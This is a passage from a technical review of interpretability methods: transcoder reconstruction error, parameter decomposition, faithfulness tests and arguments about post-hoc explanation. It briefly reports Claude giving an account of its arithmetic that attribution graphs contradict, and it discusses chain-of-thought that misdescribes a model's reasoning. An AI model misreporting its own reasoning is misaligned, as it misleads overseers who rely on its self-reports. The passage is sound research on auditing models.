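| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but not too confidently, and where that token was rare and had not appeared earlier. They also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, which could otherwise dominate the FVU. Almost all of these tokens were at the start of a text.

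The fairest comparison is with the uniform budget, because the two designs differ only in how they choose features. Sharing the budget across layers lowered the average FVU by 0.57 percentage points and raised the replacement score by 0.04. In the middle layers, 15 to 19, FVU fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, but more than 38% of the variance remained unexplained even with the extra features. FVU rose in the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points.

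The gap of five points to JumpReLU is harder to interpret. About 41% of the JumpReLU CLT's features were dead, meaning that they had not been active on any of the last 8 million or so training tokens, compared with about 3% for the TopK designs. It also missed its intended budget of 360. Zhuo and colleagues had trained it with a penalty from Gemma Scope 2, the collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in 2025 as the successor to Gemma Scope:

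penalty = (2λ / T) × (L0 − T)²

where T is the target number of active features. Close to the target, an extra feature costs almost nothing but still improves the reconstruction, so training settled at 452.

A different training method might have done better. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs of the designs they tried. They used the tanh penalty from the original CLT work and warned that it needs careful tuning. TopK's advantage may be partly that it is easier to train well.

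JumpReLU also had the second-best replacement score despite having the worst FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through the graph. A higher replacement score can therefore reflect more active features as well as greater accuracy. Cross-Layer TopK beat JumpReLU on both measures with 20% fewer features, but errors still accounted for 38% of the influence in its graphs. The study did not test whether people could interpret the features.

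### How much larger would the dictionary need to be?

Zhuo and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. The FVU fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer, and to k^−0.13, where k is the average number of active features per layer. Doubling m reduced the FVU by about 11%, and doubling k reduced it by about 9%.

Halving the error by increasing only the number of features, m, would take 2^(1/0.16), or about 76, times as many features, which is 2.5 million per layer and 90 million in total. Each of the CLT's 36 encoders and 666 decoders would have to grow by the same factor. Halving it by increasing only the number of active features per token, k, would take about 207 times as many, or roughly 75,000. If the two effects multiply, increasing both m and k elevenfold would be enough, but a reader would then have about 4,000 active features to examine for every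 token.

These are long extrapolations. The fit for m covers only 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, a fourfold range, and the fit for k covers 5 to 20. Zhuo and colleagues used a formula without a floor, but a floor could easily go undetected over so narrow a range. For three layers of Gemma 2 2B, Zaher and colleagues found exponents between 0.12 and 0.23 using formulas without a floor, and 0.38 to 0.40 using formulas with one.

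To see how much this could matter, suppose the CLT's error also has a shrinking part with an exponent of 0.4, plus a floor. Near the largest size tested, the apparent exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the error that can still shrink:

0.16 = 0.4 × share

In that case, 40% of the 27% FVU, or about 11 percentage points, could still disappear. About 16 points would remain, so no number of features would halve the error. The published results neither show that this is the case nor rule it out.

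Better engineering makes larger dictionaries easier to train. Because Cross-Layer TopK always has 360 active features, Zhuo and colleagues could skip the calculations for inactive ones, which cut each training step on 128 processors from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. The cost of training still kept them from trying larger CLTs.

### What the other remedies cost

The most direct way to reduce the error is to let more features be active. Up to a point, this can also improve the features. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features were better at recovering known concepts such as sentiment, and that removing one feature affected fewer of the possible next tokens. But explanations of the features in terms of simple text patterns became less accurate. At 512 active features, in a layer with only 768 dimensions, many features were active on a large share of tokens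 and both improvements reversed. The SAE had begun to represent each activation with a set of general-purpose directions, which were noticeably harder to interpret.

For circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues recommend training the replacement model with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the graph. More of what the graph leaves out is then pruned features, which a researcher can restore, and less is error.

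Adaptive budgets keep the number of features down, but they can create a mismatch between training and use. BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, at 26.98%. It chooses features by comparing tokens within a batch, which is impossible when studying a single prompt, so each feature needs a fixed threshold estimated from earlier batches. These estimates were too high, so the average number of active features fell from 360 to 289 and the FVU rose to 29.04%. Cross-Layer TopK avoids this problem because it compares only features of the same token, but it reconstructs the last layers mostly from features that start much earlier. This makes it more dependent on connections that may skip steps in the original model.

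### A linear path around the features

A skip transcoder, which Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a second route from the input of an MLP to its output:

ŷ = D a + S m + c

As before, m is the MLP's input and a is the list of feature activations. The new matrix S acts directly on m and has no sparsity penalty. If part of what the MLP does is close to linear, S can reproduce that part, so the features only have to reproduce the rest.

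This lowers the reconstruction error at the same number of active features, but the features no longer account for the whole reconstruction. The rest comes from S, one large matrix that acts on every direction at once and has no concepts attached to it. A researcher can still trace influence back through S because it is linear, which isn't possible with an error node, but S is much harder to read than a short list of features.

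Lindsey and colleagues tested skip transcoders on GPT-2. The reconstruction error fell, but the replacement score generally got worse, except when very few features were active. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, skip transcoders seemed to have some advantage over ordinary transcoders, though a smaller one than CLTs had. They think the skip path may pass along errors from earlier layers. If the input m contains an error δ, an ordinary transcoder reacts to it only through its features, while the skip path also adds S δ to the output. Errors can then affect the final prediction more, even though they are smaller at each layer.

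### Training on the model's output

Reconstruction error treats every direction in an activation as equally important, whether or not later layers use it. End-to-end training instead runs the model with the reconstruction in place and trains the dictionary to keep the predictions the same. In its simplest form, the loss is

KL(original predictions ‖ spliced predictions) + sparsity penalty

The dictionary can then leave out parts of the activation that don't affect the output. This explains why the SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested could have longer error vectors than ordinary SAEs and still change the output less.

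End-to-end training has a drawback because many different computations can produce the same output. Suppose the first of two MLPs adds 3 along a direction that only the final layer uses, and the second adds 2. Transcoders that add 5 and 0 give exactly the same prediction, so training on the output alone would not correct them, even though neither matches its MLP. Ordinary training would penalize both errors. End-to-end training can therefore improve the predictions by using features that lead to the right output without necessarily explaining the activations at a particular place.

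In their work on circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders end to end. This lowered the replacement model's KL divergence but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score. Training on predictions does not necessarily shrink the errors in the activations, and an attribution graph must still represent those errors as nodes.

One can also keep the dictionary fixed and fine-tune the language model around it. The later layers then learn to work with reconstructed activations, which should reduce the increase in loss even if the reconstruction error stays the same. But the features now belong to a modified model. Suppose the original model recognises an unusual kind of fraud through a feature that the dictionary lacks. After fine-tuning, the model might lose this ability or learn another method, and in both cases the explanation would be wrong about the original.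 This matters less if the developer deploys the modified model with the dictionary in place. The explanation would then describe the system that people use, though that system may perform worse than the original.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids reconstructing activations. It splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the original:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

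Each part reads one direction v in its input x and writes one direction u, so its output is (v · x) u. There can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions, which allows for superposition. The last term, Δ, is the original matrix minus the sum of the parts. With every part and Δ switched on, the matrices are exactly the original ones, so the activation error is zero on every input, not just on one prompt.

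The aim is to find parts, only a few of which matter at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the version that splits each matrix into such parts and tested it on toy models. According to Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, the previous version required too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings to use on larger models. Christensen and Smith (2025) then used the new version to recover a known two-step circuit in a toy transformer and to find parts related to golf and basketball in GPT-2 small.

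*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the 2026 successor, VPD, to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 usable parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Some of these parts describe attention patterns that spread over several heads, which transcoders cannot capture.

A separate neural network predicts how important each part is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then checks whether the model still works when the unimportant parts are weakened or removed. It has to try different combinations of these parts, because removing all of them at once can be misleading. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both count as important. VPD tries random combinations and also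 searches for the most damaging ones.

The remainder appears again in the following tests, which leave out Δ and measure the loss on new text. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
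| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing Δ alone does little harm. Most of the gap comes from removing the thousands of parts that supposedly don't matter on a given input. An explanation that lists only the important parts describes a model whose perplexity is about 26% higher than the original's. The omitted parts are easier to study than a reconstruction error, because each is a known piece of the weights that a researcher can examine. But listing them all would give up the short explanation that made the method attractive.

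Removing the most damaging combinations of parts labelled unimportant does much more harm. After 20 steps of searching for such a combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that guessed uniformly among all tokens would diverge by at most 10.8 nats, so after 160 steps the damaged model must have been confidently wrong. The parts labelled unimportant are therefore safe to remove in most combinations, but not all. The researchers think complete resistance to such a search is not necessarily desirable, so it is unclear how much resistance a good decomposition should have.

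The VPD researchers also compare their recovered compute of 8 to 27% with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison favours VPD, because this measure penalises strong models such as GPT-4 more heavily. The researchers caution that the two models may also differ in how efficiently they used their training compute.

In a fairer test, the researchers replaced all four MLPs of the same small model with either VPD parts or transcoders. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, whether the researchers counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But VPD, unlike ordinary transcoders, trains on the model's output. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better on tests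 that differed from its training.

In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The model they decomposed is about 1/120 the size of the 8-billion-parameter model that Zhuo and colleagues studied. Detailed results exist for only this one small model, so there is no scaling law yet to indicate whether the loss from leaving out "unimportant" parts would grow or shrink with model size.

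## What the reconstruction error does not measure

A replacement with no reconstruction error could still explain a model wrongly, because a transcoder can produce the right MLP output through steps that the MLP does not take. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where different algorithms return the same sorted list. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement works by the same steps as the original.

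The problem arises because transcoders, unlike SAEs, describe computation. An SAE's description of an activation is valid if its features are interpretable and add up to that activation, whatever the model does next. A transcoder also implies something about how the MLP computes its output from its input. It has only one nonlinear step per layer and has to match the original after each one. This limits how far its computation can differ from the MLP's, but Olah shows that the two can still differ.

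To test faithfulness, researchers change something in both models and compare the effects. In a local replacement model, an MLP's output is T(m) + e, where T is the transcoder and e is the error from the original run. If the input m changes by δ, the outputs change by

original: MLP(m + δ) − MLP(m)

replacement: T(m + δ) − T(m)

The error e is a constant, so it cancels out. The size of e therefore doesn't determine the result of this test.

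### A transcoder that memorizes an example

Olah studied a case in which the correct mechanism is known. The original model returns the absolute value of each number in its input, which takes two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Many of the numbers are 0, and the others lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that is active on p and adds a multiple of p to the output:

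p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The original model processes the input p like any other, so the transcoder's feature for p reflects the transcoder's memorization rather than how the model works. The feature would be faithful if the model had also memorized p.

A simplified version shows that this can happen without reconstruction error. Suppose inputs are never negative, and the training data contain only p and inputs with a single nonzero number. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorizing feature has an activation of 1 on p and 0 on everything else. The feature for the first number can become ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals x₁ when the other two numbers are 0, but is 0 on p. If the features for the second and third numbers change the same way, the transcoder has no error on its training data. It needs one active feature for p, while the faithful solution needs three, so the sparsity penalty favours the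 unfaithful solution.

The original and the transcoder differ on other inputs. If the first number of p falls from 1 to 0.9, the first three outputs of the original become (0.9, 1, 1), but those of the transcoder become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). For an input that starts with (1, 1, 0), the original returns (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0).

In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorization depended on how often p appeared multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. His proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Calculating both matrices in full would cost too much, but one can estimate the difference by averaging

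‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖²

over random vectors v. This amounts to using the perturbation test, with very small perturbations, as a training objective.

Jacobian matching removed the memorizing feature from the toy model, although some other features remained slightly wrong. It may be harder to use on a language model, because a transcoder could learn barely active features with large weights, which would improve its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will contain small effects from those other features, and a good explanation should leave those effects out. Olah describes the results as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them.

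### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can be unfaithful in another way, because their features can write directly to later layers. In a one-week project, a group of researchers set the weights of a tiny two-layer network by hand, so they knew every step of its computation. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the network has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the two pairs:

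n₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), n₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

n₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), n₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

r = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

Each pair that differs contributes 1 to the sum, so r is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the inputs for which r is 1 and wrote that value directly to the second layer's output. Separate transcoders for each layer, which cannot write to later layers, did learn the second step.

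The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder directions. Two directions of length 1 have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 2 if they belong to separate features. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder directions don't count toward the limit. Training therefore often favors having an active first-layer feature also write to a later layer over activating another feature there.

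Readers of the project disagreed about whether the missing step matters. One suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, because unfaithfulness seemed important only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. One model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both would give the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Another reader noted that a single layer can compute this function. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps.

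The missing step has practical consequences even if the CLT gets every answer right. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both n₁ and n₃ are 1. Setting n₁ to 0 between the layers changes the original model's answer from 1 to 0. In the CLT, the answer comes directly from the first layer and stays at 1. Anyone who used the CLT to decide where to intervene would therefore wrongly expect this change to have no effect.

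The researchers also looked for signs of the shortcut in language models. In their CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way did not show this pattern. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoder features was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because a CLT is meant to represent a repeated feature only once, at an early layer, so some concentration there would occur even if no real step were missing.

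They found a more specific disagreement in how the two graphs explain Gemma 2 2B's completion of a phrase from the MIT software licence. The model follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggests that the model memorized the licence.

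One reader thought this might just be a feature the CLT had missed. The researchers answered that the training objective makes such omissions likely, but acknowledged that they didn't know which graph was right. The same uncertainty applies to the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features described earlier, which appears in the per-layer graph but not in the CLT graph.

One possible solution is to sum the lengths of the decoder directions separately for each layer, so that writing to more layers is penalized more. A reader who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, but have not tested this.

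### Perturbation tests on a language model

In one of two tests of their CLTs' faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the later features changed in the original model. The measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores in the graphs. This correlation compares rankings, and 1 would mean that both put the connections in the same order.

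Part of this agreement follows from the design of the test. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another "nearly forced" to match the graph. If a graph shows that feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the indirect effect on C is a better test of the graph. The correlation of 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

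The second test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers perturbed both models at a single token position and measured how the activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error would be at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even if the replacement model's changes were rescaled to minimize it. Most of the error at that layer therefore comes from a difference in direction.

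The match became much worse over the following layers. The direction of the changes gradually became less accurate, while their size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalization factors causes much of the error in size. In the original model, normalization responds to a perturbation and limits its growth, but the local replacement model keeps using the factors computed before the perturbation.

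Larger dictionaries reduced the CLTs' reconstruction error but did not make them more faithful. The direction of the changes was about as accurate as with smaller dictionaries, or slightly less so, and the problems with the size of the changes were worse. Reducing the error further, as discussed in the previous section, may therefore do little to improve faithfulness. Per-layer transcoders had similar scores for direction, so this test does not show that the shortcuts available to CLTs make them less faithful overall.

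The successful interventions in many case studies test much broader claims than these results do, although the two seem to conflict. In one well-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows Texas features becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such a test is partly independent of the replacement model. The features come from the CLT, but the answer comes from the original model, so the prediction could have failed.

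The result is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but it does not confirm every connection in the graph. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little.

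Failed interventions can be misleading as well. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy among CLT features. If several features do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though the graph describes their role correctly.

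### Gaps that do not appear as error nodes

Attribution graphs can also omit important parts of a computation without showing any error. The largest omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Models can predict "Sally" using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. Such a graph could still have a high replacement score, because the score is calculated with the attention patterns frozen.

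The same thing happens when the model is asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that marks the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments found three "correct answer" features that are crucial, probably because they direct attention to that option. The perturbation tests could not have revealed this gap, because they also kept the attention patterns fixed.

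In principle, one can also break down attention into features. Before normalization across positions, the score that determines how much one position attends to another has the form

score = qᵀ W k

where q and k are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, leaving aside rescaling, and W comes from the weights of the attention head. If q and k are each a sum of features and errors, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs. With 100 terms on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to examine. Errors matter here too. If features made up 80% of each vector and all contributions had the same sign and similar weight, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score, and every other pair would involve an error.

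Researchers have since started to address this, both in the OpenMOSS work mentioned earlier and in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*. The latter, which Draye and colleagues cite, is a follow-up in the same online series as the original CLT work. The review by Lindsey and colleagues describes an extension for attention that nobody had yet reproduced on open models when they wrote it.

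Reconstruction error also does not measure the role of inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan. This suppression helps explain why the model answers, but the graph omits it because it shows only active features. No error node marks the omission, because the CLT correctly predicts that the suppressed features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

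The third gap is between a feature and its label. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every possible input, and they found that they had mislabelled several features. One feature that they thought represented sums ending in 5 actually detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Such mistakes are much harder to notice for features related to refusal or harm, because nobody can list all the inputs. Labels can also be too general. The researchers tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A feature labelled "say 'during'" would therefore represent only some of the situations in which the model says it.

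Lindsey and colleagues describe a related problem with how features divide up a computation. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Even if these features predict the right answer for every sum, the simpler rule behind the answers may be hard to see from them.

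### Comparing trained features with random ones

Interpretable features might make these problems less serious if a dictionary full of recognisable concepts were unlikely to arise by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. The "frozen decoder" version kept the feature directions at random values, and the "frozen encoder" version kept the detection directions at random values. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let the feature directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

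The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active per token. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without affecting other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
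|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a separate test, a language model predicted each feature's activity from a written description, as in the comparison by Engels and colleagues. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

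The paper concludes that the standard measures cannot show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is fair for probing and causal editing, where fully trained SAEs had no statistically significant advantage over partly random ones in about a third of comparisons. But the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, so reconstruction error was the best of these measures at distinguishing the two.

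The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn real features. The encoder could also learn freely in both versions with a restricted decoder, and probing depends only on when features are active, so their good results are less surprising.

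The paper's experiment with artificial features gives stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. The low recovery rate mentioned earlier applied to three of the four SAE designs. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features but explained about the same share of the variance, so reconstruction error could not show which dictionary was closest to the truth. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar problem when SAEs are trained repeatedly with limited computation. Their reconstruction error can appear to have settled even though the feature directions from different runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

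Another baseline randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Some of the SAEs' features may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated method of describing features.

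*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It did not test transcoders, where random directions might do better or worse.

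## Whether the remainder is a decisive disadvantage

The best-known argument against explaining models after training is older than the use of SAEs on language models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, was writing about models that help to decide on bail, parole and medical treatment. In that setting, an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

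- An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more.
- Any other explanation is wrong on some inputs.
- People who use the explanation cannot know whether it is right in a particular case.
- They therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the model it is supposed to explain.

Her example is an explanation model that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and because nobody knows when, people have reason to doubt all of its explanations.

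### Must an explanation be wrong?

Error nodes weaken the premise that users cannot know where an explanation fails, because they show where the features leave part of the computation unexplained. A researcher can rely more on a graph in which errors supply 10% of the influence than on one in which they supply 80%. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that people can learn from approximate explanations if they know where these depart from the truth, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false.

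But error nodes reveal only reconstruction failures. Rudin also describes explanations that make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

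Accuracy cannot settle such a dispute, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a model flags everyone with more than two past arrests, and in the available data these are exactly the people who live in one district. A rule that flags residents of the district would match every prediction while using different information. The transcoder that memorized an example without any reconstruction error failed in the same way. Perturbation tests can detect this failure even though error nodes cannot.

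*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also argues, correctly, that a model built to be interpretable only approximates the world, so it relies on simplification just as post-hoc explanation does. But a short list of rules for predicting arrests is exactly what the model computes, even if the rules are wrong about people. A sparse dictionary may be wrong about the model itself, which matters more to someone checking whether the model is safe.

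*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics who go further than Rudin and hold that a post-hoc explanation matches the model's reasoning only by chance. They point to methods that produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models, a result similar to the one for SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. But chance does not easily explain successful interventions, such as the one that changed the answer about Dallas from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

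The premise about a perfect explanation has a different weakness, because two descriptions can be equal in what they compute without being equally hard to read. Take a network with two neurons that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For every x, y equals x, so "the network returns its input" is a perfect explanation and much simpler than the network. Rudin anticipates this reply, noting in parentheses that the original model would then be interpretable. On that reading, her argument applies only to models with no readable equivalent, and nobody knows whether large language models have one.

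Researchers are still far from finding an explanation that is both short and exact. Parameter decomposition, for example, no longer matches the original model exactly once they leave out enough parts to make the explanation short. Rudin is right that current replacement models are wrong somewhere, as every measurement of their error confirms, but that doesn't mean they are useless.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes two flaws in the reasoning that language models write out before answering. The reasoning may describe a process that did not produce the answer, which is actively misleading. Or it may leave out a shortcut that the model took, which makes it "lossy, not false" and still useful if someone checks it. In these terms, an error node is an omission, whereas a transcoder feature is false if it performs a step that the MLP does not.

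An incomplete explanation can still show that another explanation is false. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the usual method of adding digits and carrying the one. Attribution graphs showed that it had instead used lookup features for numbers of about that size, along with features for calculating the sum. Despite their error nodes, the graphs were complete enough to contradict Claude's account.

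### What training for explanation guarantees

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, bases its argument on how a model was trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue as follows:

- Standard training rewards a language model only for its predictions.
- Methods that explain a model after training assume that it has some further structure, such as representations that divide into meaningful concepts.
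- Nothing in standard training ensures that this structure exists.
- The resulting explanations therefore come with no guarantee of being faithful.

Madsen and colleagues accept that these methods may work in particular cases, and a researcher can look for evidence that they do by intervening on the model. The argument favours their approach only if designing a model for interpretability provides guarantees that such tests cannot.

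Their model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module between the transformer and the final output layer. This module expresses the transformer's result as a sum of concepts and a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave out. The logit of a possible next token, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, is then

logit = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + ρ

where each φ is the contribution of one concept and ρ is the contribution of the residual. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions:

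| Condition | Meaning | How far the design ensures it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in producing the output | Fully, because the output layer reads them |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how an edit will change the logit, within a set tolerance | Fully for edits to concept contributions, because the logit is a sum |
| Validity | The edited states resemble states from training | For inputs with some words hidden, because training includes such inputs, and for concept edits within the usual range |
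| Interpretation | Each concept's label describes what it encodes | Only testing can show this |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction | Only measurement can show this |

An SAE just before the output layer of an ordinary model would give an exact sum of the same form as Steerling's, with the SAE's reconstruction error in place of ρ. Suppose two concepts in Steerling contribute 3 and 1 to a logit, and the residual contributes 2. Removing the larger concept lowers the logit from 6 to exactly 3. Leaving normalization aside, removing an SAE feature that contributes 3 would also lower the logit by exactly 3. Steerling's advantages are that the model itself computes the concepts, and that people defined their intended meanings before training.

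Those meanings can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The equation would correctly predict what happens when someone removes the concept, but anyone who read the concept's label would misunderstand why. By their definition, this is a failure of interpretation, but the architecture does not prevent it.

The equation also describes only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers calculate how active each concept is, and these layers are as hard to interpret as those in other models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They call inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

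Ameisen and colleagues could not trace one refusal back to the disguised words of the request. With this guarantee, Steerling could show how much a harm-related concept contributed to a similar refusal. Hiding one word at a time could also show which words mattered. This would be an improvement because Steerling's training includes hidden words, while an ordinary model may respond unpredictably to them. But neither result would show how the layers recognised a harmful request in scrambled text.

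The two approaches also overlap. The definition includes fine-tuning, which earlier work used to train models on inputs with hidden words. A developer could therefore add some of these guarantees to an existing model, though Madsen and colleagues expect them to be weaker than those from pretraining.

They also object that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation depends on which of them training happened to produce. That is a problem for general claims about how models solve a task, but less so for an audit of one particular model. If two models work differently, correct explanations of them should differ too. A more troubling problem, which Madsen and colleagues also point out, is that SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features.

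### Positive claims and claims of absence

The argument from safety concerns what the remainder might hide. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. Earlier results suggest a specific reason for concern:

- The behaviour that matters most for safety may be rare or may occur only on unusual inputs.
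- Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and they often reconstruct unfamiliar text badly.
- The remainder is therefore especially likely to contain what an auditor most needs to find.

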